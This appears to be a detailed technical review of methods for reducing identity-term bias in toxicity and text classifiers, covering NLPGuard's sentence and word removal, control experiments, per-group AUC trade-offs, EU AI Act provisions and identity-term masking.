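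Slurs may explain part of the gap between 9 and 93. GPT-3.5-Turbo was instructed to identify which characteristic a word refers to, with no exception for slurs. Slurs refer to groups, but they are also common in toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues' list is mostly neutral terms. If the 93 words include slurs, some reasonable evidence of toxicity is being counted as bias, and sentence removal deletes some of the clearest examples of abuse.

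### Five ways to edit the training data

Greco and colleagues edited Detoxify's 159,571 training comments in five ways and fine-tuned a new BERT model on each version. Besides sentence removal and word removal, they tested three kinds of replacement:

- swapping each listed word for one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of numerical word representations
- adding a new copy of the comment for each of the five neighbours
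- swapping each listed word for a more general one, as "animal" is for "dog"

The NLPGuard paper justifies sentence removal on the grounds that a protected word may occur in more training examples of one class, which could teach the classifier that the word is crucial for recognising that class. It cites Idrissi and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues as evidence that subsampling is an easy and effective way to balance data. However, those experiments kept every example from the smallest group, so they support this explanation of the problem better than they support removing sentences to fix it.

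The table shows the results on Wikipedia comments. The last column gives the number of words in the new reliance count that were among the original 93.

| Training data | Change in comments | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | AUC | Reliance count | From the original 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Detoxify) | – | 0.815 | 0.926 | 0.986 | 93 | 93 |
| Sentence removal | −6,000 | 0.816 | 0.934 | 0.981 | 37 | 16 |
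| Word removal | 0 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.981 | 40 | 21 |
| One neighbour | 0 | 0.812 | 0.926 | 0.983 | 56 | 36 |
| Five added copies | +108,000 | 0.783 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 80 | 50 |
| More general word | 0 | 0.812 | 0.927 | 0.983 | 51 | 32 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. It is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments, while weighted F1 gives the larger class more weight. The AUC here is an average over Detoxify's six labels, which include toxicity, threats and insults.

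Sentence removal deleted 6,000 comments, cut the reliance count by 60% and hardly changed macro F1. Word removal kept all the comments, had a higher macro F1 and cut the count by only three fewer words out of 400. That difference is too small to favour either method, given that two explanation techniques disagreed on 93 of the 400 words for the same model. In this experiment, sentence removal had no clear advantage over word removal.

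The 37 remaining words include 16 from the original list, although the new model was fine-tuned without any comments containing those words. This fits the earlier explanation that BERT retains associations from pretraining. The other 21 words are new. Some may be proxies that the classifier used in place of the deleted words, while others may previously have ranked just below the top 400. All five edited models had between 19 and 30 new protected words, so sentence removal is not the only method that produces them.

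Greco and colleagues suggest that replacement did worse because the substitutes can also be protected words. For instance, "lesbian" might be a near neighbour of "gay". Adding copies had the weakest effect on the count and gave the lowest F1. The copies made up about 40% of the enlarged training set.

### The change in errors

Greco and colleagues report that both kinds of removal reduced false positives, but they don't say how many toxic comments each model missed. The two F1 scores allow a partial answer. If p is the share of test comments that are toxic:

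macro F1 = (F1 toxic + F1 harmless) / 2

weighted F1 = p × F1 toxic + (1 − p) × F1 harmless

Solving for the toxic class gives:

F1 toxic = macro F1 − (weighted F1 − macro F1) / (1 − 2p)

The table below assumes that 9.6% of the test comments are toxic, the same share as in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data.

| Training data | F1 on toxic comments | F1 on harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.678 | 0.952 |
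| Sentence removal | 0.670 | 0.962 |
| Word removal | 0.692 | 0.964 |

A drop in false positives alone would raise the F1 on toxic comments. But F1 fell slightly under sentence removal, so the model must also have missed more toxic comments than Detoxify did, as theory predicts. The same conclusion follows for any p below one half.

The drop is small, however, and did not recur when Greco and colleagues repeated sentence removal with a different word list. For that experiment, the same calculation gives an F1 of 0.683 on toxic comments, slightly above the original. Sentence removal may therefore lower F1 on toxic comments, but these results do not establish that it does.

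### What a lower reliance count means

A reliance count depends on how words rank, not on how much influence they have. If retraining halved the contribution of every word, the same words would fill the top 400 and the count would stay at 93. An identity term can also drop out of the top 400 because other words have risen above it.

A more serious problem is that NLPGuard examines only the comments that a model flags. If a retrained classifier never flagged comments containing "gay", even abusive ones, the reliance count would fall. A lower count could therefore mean either that the classifier has learned to ignore the word or that it misses abuse of gay people.

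The evaluation also used Integrated Gradients and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same Wikipedia test comments from which they had been used to select the 93 words. Scores for rare words are noisy, so some of the 93 would probably have dropped out after any retraining and been replaced by other protected words. The total of 37 is therefore better evidence of an improvement than the 16 original words that remained. Having the two experts mark the new top words, or ranking the words with SHAP, would have been a more independent check.

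Wang and colleagues tested how well such explanations detect individual unfairness. Several techniques did well, including occlusion, which deletes a word and records the change in the score. Integrated Gradients was not among the best. Techniques that measured only how strongly a word influenced the score did considerably better than those that also had to determine the direction of the influence. NLPGuard also has to determine direction, because it ranks words that push a comment towards "toxic".

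Wang and colleagues suggest that influence scores were a poor guide to the fairest model because debiasing changes a model's behavior, which alters the explanations. Comparisons between an original model and a debiased one are therefore less trustworthy than comparisons within one model. This concern applies to Greco and colleagues' main result, which compares an original model with debiased ones.

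The paper's sample sentences give some direct evidence of improvement. After retraining, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.00 for the sentence about black people and from 0.88 to 0.16 for the one about gay people. A sentence that combined swearing about a city with the same remark about black people still scored 0.98. However, the paper attributes these scores to sentence removal in one place and to word removal in another. Four hand-picked sentences are also weak evidence of error rates on real comments.

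### Company reviews

Developers often use classifiers on text that differs from the training data. To test this case, Greco and colleagues applied Detoxify to 439,163 anonymous employee reviews of American companies, written between 2008 and 2020. The website that published the reviews moderates them, and Detoxify flagged only 7,224, or 1.6%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo marked as protected 76 of the 400 words that contributed most to these flags. Greco and colleagues deleted the Wikipedia training comments that contained any of the 76 words, again about 6,000 comments, and retrained the model.

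| Training data | Reliance count on reviews | From the original 76 | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 (19%) | 76 | 0.815 | 0.986 |
| Sentence removal | 16 (4%) | 8 | 0.824 | 0.979 |
| Word removal | 19 (5%) | 11 | 0.825 | 0.983 |

The 79% reduction is larger than on Wikipedia comments, and it shows that a developer can choose the words from unlabelled text in the new setting. But the reviews have no human labels, so the F1 and AUC scores come from the Wikipedia test set, and it is unknown whether the retrained models judged the reviews more accurately. A model that flagged fewer reviews would also have fewer words to rank, and the paper does not report how many reviews each retrained model flagged.

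### Deleting from one class at a time

The sentiment experiment used 163,000 tweets and 37,000 Reddit comments about India's 2019 general election, each labelled negative, neutral or positive. Greco and colleagues trained BERT on 160,000 of these texts. GPT-3.5-Turbo marked as protected 16 of the 200 words that contributed most to negative predictions and 11 of the 200 that contributed most to positive predictions.

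This time they edited each class separately, deleting about 5,000 negative training texts that contained any of the 16 words and about 8,000 positive texts that contained any of the 11. The number of protected words fell from 16 to 8 for negative predictions and from 11 to 5 for positive ones, while F1 remained at 0.96. Word removal also left F1 unchanged, but it lowered neither count because other protected words replaced the 14 of 16 negative words and 9 of 11 positive words that it displaced.

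Removing sentences worked better than removing words in the NLPGuard experiments. But if sentences that mention a group are deleted only from the negatively labeled examples, the association can reverse, and the classifier then treats the group's name as evidence against the negative label.

The reliance count would record this reversal as a success, because it counts words that push a text towards "negative" and the name would now push in the opposite direction. The name might reappear among the words for positive predictions, but only if it ranked in the top 200.

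The unchanged F1 limits how much damage the deletion could have done. If the data was split randomly into training and test sets, about 3,250 of the 40,000 test texts are of the same kind as the deleted ones, either negative texts with a word from the negative list or positive texts with one from the positive list. Misclassifying half of them would have lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. F1 could have stayed at about 0.96 with roughly 400 more errors, or one in eight of these texts. A complete reversal therefore seems unlikely, perhaps because other words in these texts made their sentiment clear. A partial reversal could still have occurred, and only a separate score for those 3,250 texts would reveal it.

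In the released software, one-sided deletion is optional. According to NLPGuard's *Moderator API Documentation*, the program by default deletes words or sentences from all classes, regardless of which class a word was identified for. The package page from Greco and colleagues illustrates the alternative with a classifier that recognises nurses, where words identified for "nurse" would lead to edits only in nurses' biographies. With sentence removal and a list containing "she", that setting would delete every nurse's biography containing "she", and the classifier could learn that "she" makes nursing less likely.

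### Occupations and common words

Greco and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict occupations from online biographies, the task in their experiments with the most direct consequences for individuals. They used 255,710 biographies for training and built a separate yes-or-no classifier for each occupation. For this task they tested word removal but not sentence removal, reasoning that word removal had similar effects and suits more datasets.

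The experiments compared NLPGuard with two methods that change how the model is trained instead of changing the data. Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR) adds a penalty to reduce overfitting to particular words. Iterative Null-space Projection (INLP) removes information about gender from the model's internal representation. The table shows reliance counts for all nine protected characteristics, so it leaves out INLP, which handles only gender in these experiments.

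| Occupation | Original count | Word removal | EAR | Macro F1, original | Macro F1, word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 43 | 27 | 27 | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| Attorney | 18 | 8 | 11 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Journalist | 32 | 18 | 21 | 0.886 | 0.887 |
| Physician | 24 | 16 | 28 | 0.936 | 0.939 |

Word removal cut the counts by 43% on average and had little effect on F1, except in the nurse classifier. When Greco and colleagues removed only gendered words, the counts fell by 79% on average, but most were small to begin with. The nurse classifier went from 11 gendered words to 2, the journalist classifier from 3 to 2, and the other two from 2 to 0 each.

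INLP reduced the gendered words about as much, but its macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.82. The comparison disadvantages INLP because Greco and colleagues trained only the last layer with INLP but the whole network with the other methods.

The NLPGuard paper advises against sentence removal when the terms are common words such as "he" and "she", or when the training set is small or imbalanced. In these cases, deleting sentences could cause a "significant and unacceptable decrease" in accuracy, so the paper recommends word removal instead.

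Their own toxicity experiments do not test this warning, because the listed words were uncommon. All 93 words led to only about 6,000 deletions, whereas "black" alone appears in 1,123 comments in Dixon and colleagues' slightly smaller Wikipedia set. Pronouns such as "he" almost certainly appear in far more than 6,000 comments, so they cannot have been on the list. The small loss of accuracy applies to a list of mostly rare words and a large training set, and can't be assumed for a list of common terms.

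### The missing comparisons

The largest omission is error rates by group. The test set has human labels for 42% of its comments, about 64,000. Greco and colleagues could have used these to measure how often each model flagged harmless comments containing "gay" or "Muslim", and how often it missed toxic ones. They instead reported the measure that fits their aim of unawareness. The results therefore can't show whether sentence removal narrowed the gap in false positive rates.

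The original classifier, Detoxify, is also an unsuitable baseline because other developers trained it, whereas Greco and colleagues trained all the edited models. Some of the differences may therefore come from the training procedure. The AUC scores suggest this, because every edited model scored between 0.979 and 0.983, below Detoxify's 0.986, whether or not comments had been removed from its training data. Fine-tuning BERT on the unedited data with the same settings would have separated the effect of the edits from that of the training procedure.

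A further control would delete 6,000 comments at random. Losing 4% of such a large dataset probably has little effect on accuracy, given that Zhou and colleagues discarded two-thirds of their tweets at random and lost almost no accuracy. The control would be more useful for the reliance count, because it would show how much the count changes when the same number of comments are deleted without regard to identity terms.

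The paper reports one result for each method and doesn't measure the variation between training runs. With sentence removal, macro F1 on the same Wikipedia test was 0.816 for one word list and 0.824 for the other. That difference is eight times the gain of 0.001 over Detoxify in the main experiment, so the claim that sentence removal slightly improved accuracy is weakly supported. The fall in the reliance count from 93 to 37 is much larger, and the count also fell substantially on the company reviews, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

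### Later work

The released package still ranks words only with Integrated Gradients. It can now use a Llama model instead of GPT to mark protected words, but Greco and colleagues warn that they have not evaluated this option. They also planned a version that would use context to edit only sentences that use a word in its protected sense. This could keep the comments about black desks and would reduce data loss.

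Related research in 2025 moved away from deletion. Barker and Kazakov (2025) had ChatGPT rewrite texts in simpler, more neutral or more formal language to weaken signals of the writer's background. Afterwards, several models predicted the writer's location significantly less accurately, which suggests that the rewriting removed some group-specific language. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) combines detecting protected attributes with classifying regard, the attitude a text expresses towards a group. Such a filter could in principle keep respectful mentions, which sentence removal also deletes. Neither paper repeats NLPGuard's sentence-removal test with the missing controls.

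### Whether the law requires unawareness

Greco and colleagues expected new laws to forbid classifiers from learning from protected attributes such as race, gender and sexual orientation. If they were right, a developer might have to remove identity terms even when doing so made error rates less equal.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains no general ban of this kind. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their datasets for biases and take measures to correct them (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). The original Article 10(5) allowed them, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

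The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission it contained to a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use AI systems (deployers) and providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. The regulation's preamble describes the detection and correction of bias as a "substantial public interest".

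Developers may process sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits this work but does not require it.

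These rules cover information about people, not the presence of certain words in a dataset. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists the special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, although the Equality Act protects both. A biography that gives someone's religion contains this kind of data. A comment that Muslims are welcome in a city does not, because it doesn't reveal any identifiable person's religion, so a developer who deletes both goes beyond what Article 4a regulates.

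Anti-discrimination law gives the unawareness argument more support. Greco and colleagues cite an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to downgrade CVs containing the word "women". An employer has good reason to prevent such a rule, whatever the AI Act says about training data. But these laws prohibit discrimination against people, so an employer also needs to know how the tool treats applicants. A reliance count does not measure this, and doing so usually requires data about which groups the applicants belong to.

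The AI Act could also complicate NLPGuard's planned use of context. The current method sends single words to an outside language model, which reveals nothing about any individual. A context-aware version would send whole sentences, which Greco and colleagues acknowledge could expose sensitive information. If a developer relied on Article 4a to process biographies that state a person's religion or health, the ban on passing such data to other parties could rule out an external model. The developer would then have to run the language model on their own computers or use in-house human annotators.

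## Experiments that separate what was removed from how much was removed

Deleting every comment that mentions a social group shrinks the training set, changes the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, and removes one kind of content. In the labelled Civil Comments data, this would discard 56% of the comments and lower the toxic share from 11.4% to 6.8%. If the retrained classifier then flags fewer harmless comments, any of the three changes could be the cause. Greco and colleagues could not separate them because they had no control that deleted the same number of comments at random.

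### What a control has to hold constant

Deleting random comments from the whole dataset produces a control set the same size as the set without identity comments. Deleting them at random within each class can also match the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, while leaving the link between identity mentions and toxicity intact. Apart from chance, any difference between a classifier trained on this class-matched set and one trained without identity comments must come from the content that was removed.

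Experiments that remove training sentences need to control for dataset size, because losing data can make errors more unequal without lowering accuracy. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 pretrained models on Civil Comments and on a smaller set of social media posts. They compared comments that mention a topic, such as religion, with comments that don't, on the share of toxic comments caught and the share of harmless comments flagged. The larger of the two gaps was their measure of how far a model fell short of equalized odds. On Civil Comments, this gap generally kept shrinking with more training data after accuracy had levelled off, but on the smaller dataset it fluctuated.

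The class ratio matters within groups as well as overall. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) describes training sets with equal numbers of tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English. At first, the African American English tweets included more abusive examples and the white-aligned ones more normal examples, so there was still a misleading link between dialect and abuse. Two debiasing techniques seemed much more effective once both dialects had the same mix of classes.

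### BERT with and without identity comments

Bikkanur and Zorian held training set size constant by fine-tuning one BERT model on 360,975 Civil Comments without identity content and another on an equal number of unfiltered comments. Removing identity comments did not lower overall AUC, which was 0.973 without them and 0.970 with them.

The results by group were different. Each cell below gives the score of the model trained on the mixed comments, then the score of the model trained without identity comments.

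| Comments about | Number tested | Subgroup AUC | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 2,223 | 0.861 → 0.817 | 0.87 → 0.944 | 0.973 → 0.927 |
| Black people | 2,959 | 0.866 → 0.837 | 0.85 → 0.913 | 0.977 → 0.955 |
| White people | 5,003 | 0.870 → 0.85 | 0.87 → 0.918 | 0.974 → 0.958 |
| Muslims | 4,229 | 0.870 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.953 | 0.975 → 0.938 |
| Jews | 1,529 | 0.891 → 0.891 | 0.91 → 0.952 | 0.96 → 0.943 |
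| Mental illness | 978 | 0.927 → 0.918 | 0.92 → 0.920 | 0.97 → 0.973 |
| Men | 8,894 | 0.937 → 0.924 | 0.94 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.963 |
| Women | 10,690 | 0.937 → 0.927 | 0.955 → 0.954 | 0.959 → 0.960 |
| Christians | 8,285 | 0.938 → 0.927 | 0.936 → 0.973 | 0.973 → 0.935 |

BPSN rose for seven of the nine groups, meaning the model less often ranked harmless comments about the group above toxic comments about something else. BNSP fell for the same seven groups, so the model more often ranked abuse of the group below harmless comments about something else. Both measures barely changed for women and mental illness. Bikkanur and Zorian also plotted the scores and found that the model without identity comments often gave toxic comments about these groups scores clearly in the harmless range.

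Lower scores for all comments about a group would raise BPSN, lower BNSP and leave subgroup AUC unchanged. The results for Muslims and Jews fit this pattern, since subgroup AUC was tied. Bikkanur and Zorian overlooked the ties and wrote that the mixed model did better on every group. For gay and black people, subgroup AUC also fell, so the model had become worse at telling abuse of these groups from harmless comments about them. That would be expected of a classifier that has lost its training examples of both.

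They concluded that a training set needs comments about these groups for accurate classification, but their table supports a weaker claim. Removing those comments raised BPSN by 0.074 and lowered BNSP by 0.046 for gay people, and for black people the gain in BPSN was nearly three times the loss in BNSP. A website that most wants to avoid flagging harmless comments could reasonably prefer the model trained without comments about these groups.

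The class ratio changed less than Bikkanur and Zorian thought. They gave it as 5 harmless comments per toxic one in the mixed set and 13 in the other, and suggested that this made the second model default to "harmless" when unsure. But their own counts give:

mixed set: (1,080,902 + 106,084) / (82,933 + 20,308) ≈ 11.5

without identity comments: 1,198,776 / 91,451 ≈ 13.1

The ratio of 5 to 1 applies only to the identity comments within the mixed set. A change from 11.5 to 13.1 lowers the log-odds of toxicity by 0.13, which would reduce a score of 50% to 47%. A change from 5 to 13 would have reduced it to 28%. If every comment's score falls by the same amount in log-odds, the comments stay in the same order and none of the AUC measures change. The class ratio therefore probably doesn't explain these results, and content is the main remaining candidate.

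The same counts add up to 1,290,227 comments for each model, not 360,975. The smaller number is exactly a fifth of the full collection, so it may be the size of the test set. The total is the same for both models, so their training sets were equally large whichever number is correct.

Only 405,130 comments in the whole collection have identity labels, so at least 885,000 of the comments that Bikkanur and Zorian counted as free of identity content must have had no such labels. Some of these probably mentioned a group, which would make the two training sets more alike. Removing all identity content might therefore have had a larger effect.

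In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) found the same trade-off without deleting any data, after training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Giving more weight to rare combinations of identity and label raised BPSN for all eight groups tested, for example from 0.801 to 0.917 for gay and lesbian people. It lowered BNSP for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure, and subgroup AUC did not change. The trade-off can therefore arise whenever training weakens the link between a group's name and toxicity, even if the amount of data stays the same.

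Surana also found that a higher BPSN may not mean fewer false flags. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about gay and lesbian people from 0.17 to 0.08, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from zero to 6.4%. That is only about six comments, though the pattern was similar for comments about white people and Muslims. A website that automatically deletes comments scoring above 0.9 would have wrongly deleted more harmless comments after reweighting. Bikkanur and Zorian did not report false positive rates, so their classifier could have had the same problem.

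### Ratios and gaps in a smaller, balanced set

Reichert and colleagues changed the size, class ratio and content of the training data together. They replaced 721,950 comments, about 8% of them toxic, with 200,000 comments, half toxic and half harmless, with identity mentions in half of each class. Harmless examples fell from roughly 664,000 to 100,000, while toxic ones rose from about 58,000 to 100,000. More than half of the new toxic examples must have been repeats or generated text.

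Their best model was a two-layer neural network that used word frequencies and had no pretraining. On the original test set, its AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 and its F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.75. In all four models they trained on both datasets, false positive rates rose both for comments that mention an identity and for other comments. Each pair of rates in the table lists the rate for comments that mention an identity first. The LSTM is a network that reads words in order.

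| Model | Original data | Balanced data | Ratio of the rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% / 1% | 10% / 6% | 3.0 → 1.7 | 2 → 4 |
| Two-layer network | 3% / 1% | 11% / 6% | 3.0 → 1.8 | 2 → 5 |
| Three-layer network | 2% / 1% | 14% / 9% | 2.0 → 1.6 | 1 → 5 |
| LSTM | 4% / 2% | 24% / 20% | 2.0 → 1.2 | 2 → 4 |

Reichert and colleagues compared ratios of false-positive rates and concluded that balancing had reduced bias. Measured by the difference between those rates, bias increased in every model. The two-layer network originally flagged 30 out of 1,000 harmless comments that mention an identity and 10 out of 1,000 other harmless comments. After balancing, it flagged 110 and 60, so the difference grew from 20 to 50 per 1,000.

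The ratio fell because the smaller rate grew by a larger factor. A developer can always shrink a ratio this way by adding errors for everyone. The gap can shrink when a classifier flags almost nothing, so a fair comparison needs both error rates. Rounding also makes the ratio less reliable than the gap here. The original rates of 3% and 1% could be anything from 2.5% and 1.5% to 3.5% and 0.5%, which puts the ratio between 1.7 and 7. The ratio after balancing is between about 1.6 and 2.1, so it may hardly have changed. The gap certainly widened, from at most 3 points to at least 4.

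The published false negative rates for the two-layer network before balancing, 8% for identity comments and 3% for others, make sense as shares of all comments. They can't be shares of toxic comments, because a classifier that missed at most 8% of toxic comments and flagged at most 3% of harmless ones would have an AUC of at least 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89, well above the reported 0.76. If 15% of identity comments are toxic and the network misses about half of those, the missed comments are roughly 8% of all identity comments. On this reading, the network missed about half of the toxic comments before balancing and about three in ten afterwards.

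This also casts doubt on the rise in AUC. When a classifier outputs only "toxic" or "harmless", the usual calculation reduces to:

AUC = (share of toxic comments flagged + share of harmless comments not flagged) / 2

With the miss rates above, this gives about 0.74 before balancing and 0.81 afterwards, close to the published 0.76 and 0.82. Reichert and colleagues describe the network's output as binary. If they calculated AUC from it, the score depends on the threshold and could have risen just because the network flagged more comments. Moving from 8% toxic training data to 50% raises the log-odds of every prediction by about 2.4, so a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced network is roughly equivalent to 0.08 on the original one. Testing the original network at 0.08 would have shown whether the new training data had any benefit beyond this shift in threshold.

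### Changing one kind of comment at a time

Reichert and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment when they changed the four cells separately, in steps of 10,000 comments, using the two-layer network throughout. AUC was worst with no toxic identity comments and rose sharply as they added some.

Adding toxic identity comments narrowed the gap in false positive rates between identity comments and other comments until the rates met at 10,000 toxic identity comments, after which the gap widened again. The gap in false negative rates kept narrowing. A developer who stopped at 10,000 to equalise false positive rates would therefore have left a larger gap in false negative rates than necessary.

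The effect of deleting harmless comments also depended on whether they mentioned an identity. Deleting those without an identity mention brought the two false positive rates slightly closer together, while deleting those with one pushed the rates slightly apart. This fits an explanation based on mention imbalance. Deleting harmless comments about a group makes the remaining comments about it more toxic on average relative to other comments, and deleting other harmless comments makes them less so. Each deletion also changed the dataset's size and class ratio, but size alone cannot explain why the two had opposite effects.

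They also tested the balanced network on 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mention an identity, assuming that none were toxic. It flagged 6.9% of them, and Perspective API flagged 10.3%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because the two systems had different training data, designs and thresholds. The right comparison was with the same network trained on the original data, which had flagged far fewer harmless comments in the main test.

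The texts that the balanced network misclassified included a Ramadan greeting and a tweet marking Transgender Day of Visibility. Reichert and colleagues suggest that such identities were too rare in the training data. Their balancing treated all identities as one group, so it could not correct a shortage of harmless examples about any particular identity.

### Random deletion as a control

Zhou and colleagues controlled for both size and class ratio by comparing their filtered sets with a random third of the tweets. Training on the hard tweets cut false positives on harmless identity mentions by 4 points. About 1 point of that drop came with the smaller training set, and the other 3 came from the choice of tweets. They trained three models on each set, and the standard deviation between runs was about 1 point, so the 1-point effect may be chance, but the 3-point effect probably isn't.

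Random deletion, the control, also accounts for part of the filter AFLite's effect on race. It narrowed the racial gap in flagging from 5.4 to 5.0 points, while AFLite narrowed it by 1.1 points. Random deletion also did slightly better than training on the hard tweets.

None of these filters targeted identity terms. Zhou and colleagues did not compare deleting every training tweet that contained an inoffensive minority identity term with deleting the same number of tweets at random. This would have been easy to test, because only 4.4% of the training tweets contained such a term.

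*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes this kind of control for the pretraining of small language models. Toxic sentences made up 3.39% of the training text. Removing them all significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly reduced their performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much. The performance loss therefore came from having less text, while the reduction in bias depended on which sentences were removed. Because the experiment selected sentences for toxicity, whether or not they mentioned a group, it does not show the effect of also removing harmless mentions.

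### Filtering sentences in children's medical notes

The most detailed use of random sentence deletion as a control comes from medicine. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict anxiety diagnoses from children's earlier medical notes. They trained separate models for five age groups, each with about 3,700 to 5,100 children. Half of the children had the diagnosis, and the other half were controls matched by age and sex. The models missed anxiety more often in girls than in boys.

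Notes about boys were about 500 words longer on average. Ive and colleagues suspected that much of the extra text was irrelevant to the diagnosis, so they removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive words. A word counted as highly distinctive if it was frequent in one child's notes but rare in other children's. As a control, they removed 20% of sentences at random. They also replaced names and gendered pronouns with neutral ones, which is closer to removing identity terms.

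The table shows how many percentage points higher the false negative rate was for girls than for boys.

| Age at diagnosis | Original notes | Random removal | Filter | Neutral names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| 12 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 15 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 9.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

Ive and colleagues report that the filter reduced the gap by an average of 27%, while the rounded rates in the table give about 30%. Removing sentences at random did not narrow the average gap, which suggests that the choice of sentences mattered. Replacing gendered names and pronouns with neutral ones did not narrow it either. The disparity in these notes apparently came from differences in what clinicians wrote about girls and boys, and editing the gendered words did not remove those differences.

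However, the results varied a lot by age group. The filter widened the gap for ten-year-olds from 8 to 14 points. Across the five age groups, it beat random removal by an average of 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A smaller gap also did not always mean better predictions for girls. Among five-year-olds, the gap narrowed mainly because the model missed anxiety in 34% of affected boys instead of 24%, while the rate for girls fell only from 37% to 36%. Among eight-year-olds, the model caught more cases in both sexes but wrongly predicted anxiety for 44% of healthy boys, up from 14%. The original models were right only 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

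The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in March 2026. *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) described the reduction in bias as "up to 27%", but 27% is the average. The results for individual ages range from eliminating the gap to widening it by 75%.

### Student projects, single runs and older models

The two experiments closest to sentence removal, by Bikkanur and Zorian and by Reichert and colleagues, are student projects from 2019. Both contain errors that a reader can find with simple arithmetic, and both report a single result for each model and don't measure how much that result varies across training runs.

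Changing only the random seed can greatly change a model's measured fairness. Baldini and colleagues retrained the same models on the same data with different seeds, which set the starting values of the last layers and the order of the examples. The models' equalized odds measure varied by up to 0.05 on Civil Comments, while accuracy hardly changed. On the smaller dataset, one large model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its equalized odds measure for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A researcher who trained that model once could have reported it as one of the fairest or one of the least fair.

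These figures don't translate directly into BPSN or BNSP, but they are a reason to ignore small changes in Bikkanur and Zorian's table, such as the drop of 0.009 in subgroup AUC for mental illness. The drop of 0.044 for gay people is more convincing, because with 2,223 test comments the sampling error of each AUC is only about 0.01. Agreement across the seven groups is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because all the scores come from the same two models and one unusual training run could have shifted them together.

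The best reason to believe the overall pattern is that Surana, using a different method, also found that BPSN improved and BNSP worsened. Surana calculated intervals by resampling the test comments 1,000 times, and they excluded zero for every BPSN gain and every measurable BNSP loss. The intervals do not cover variation between training runs. The direction of the trade-off is therefore credible, but its size for any one group is uncertain.

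Results from Reichert and colleagues' networks may not carry over to pretrained models. Baksi and colleagues saw a benefit from deletion only without pretraining, but removing identity comments clearly changed the behaviour of Bikkanur and Zorian's pretrained BERT. Different measures may explain the apparent conflict. Baksi and colleagues' formula counts missed abuse, while Bikkanur and Zorian's classifier improved at ranking harmless comments. A measure of missed abuse would not have detected that improvement and might have recorded the removal as a failure.

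## Comparisons with methods that keep the sentences

Bikkanur and Zorian removed both abusive and harmless comments about gay people from their classifier's training data. Other methods keep both kinds of comment and try to break the link between a group's name and the toxic label. They edit the words, add examples, change how much each example counts, or alter the model's internal representation of a comment.

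### Removing or masking the word

Removing only the identity term keeps the rest of the comment, including any insults or threats. In Greco and colleagues' toxicity experiment, this reduced the reliance count almost as much as removing the whole sentence did. But both methods leave the classifier without examples of the term.

Ramponi and Tonelli compared two ways of removing words while keeping the sentences, using posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. They ranked words and word fragments by how strongly they predicted hate across all four platforms. Two annotators then sorted the top 200, separating neutral terms such as "muslim" and "women" from slurs, which stayed in the training data as real evidence of hate. Ramponi and Tonelli either deleted the neutral terms or replaced each with the same reserved marker. They fine-tuned BERT on each platform's posts and tested every classifier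 on all four platforms.

The table shows their average results over the four tests on the training platform and the twelve tests on other platforms. The false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain one of the neutral terms. The last row shows the DataMaps filter, which keeps the most ambiguous third of the training posts, whether or not they mention a group.

| Training data | False positive rate, same platform | False positive rate, other platforms | Macro F1, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms |
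|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.4% | 23.6% | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| Terms deleted | 13.3% | 17.2% | 72.0 | 62.6 |
| Terms masked | 9.1% | 11.8% | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Most ambiguous third of posts | 18.5% | 26.0% | 71.5 | 62.8 |

Masking, which replaces identity terms with a marker, lowered the false positive rate in all 16 tests and roughly halved the average. Deleting the terms helped less, and it raised the rate for classifiers trained on Stormfront and tested on Reddit or Twitter posts. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that when a term is deleted, the classifier associates the surrounding words with hate instead. With masking, it can associate the marker with hate, which does no harm in testing because the marker never appears in the test posts.

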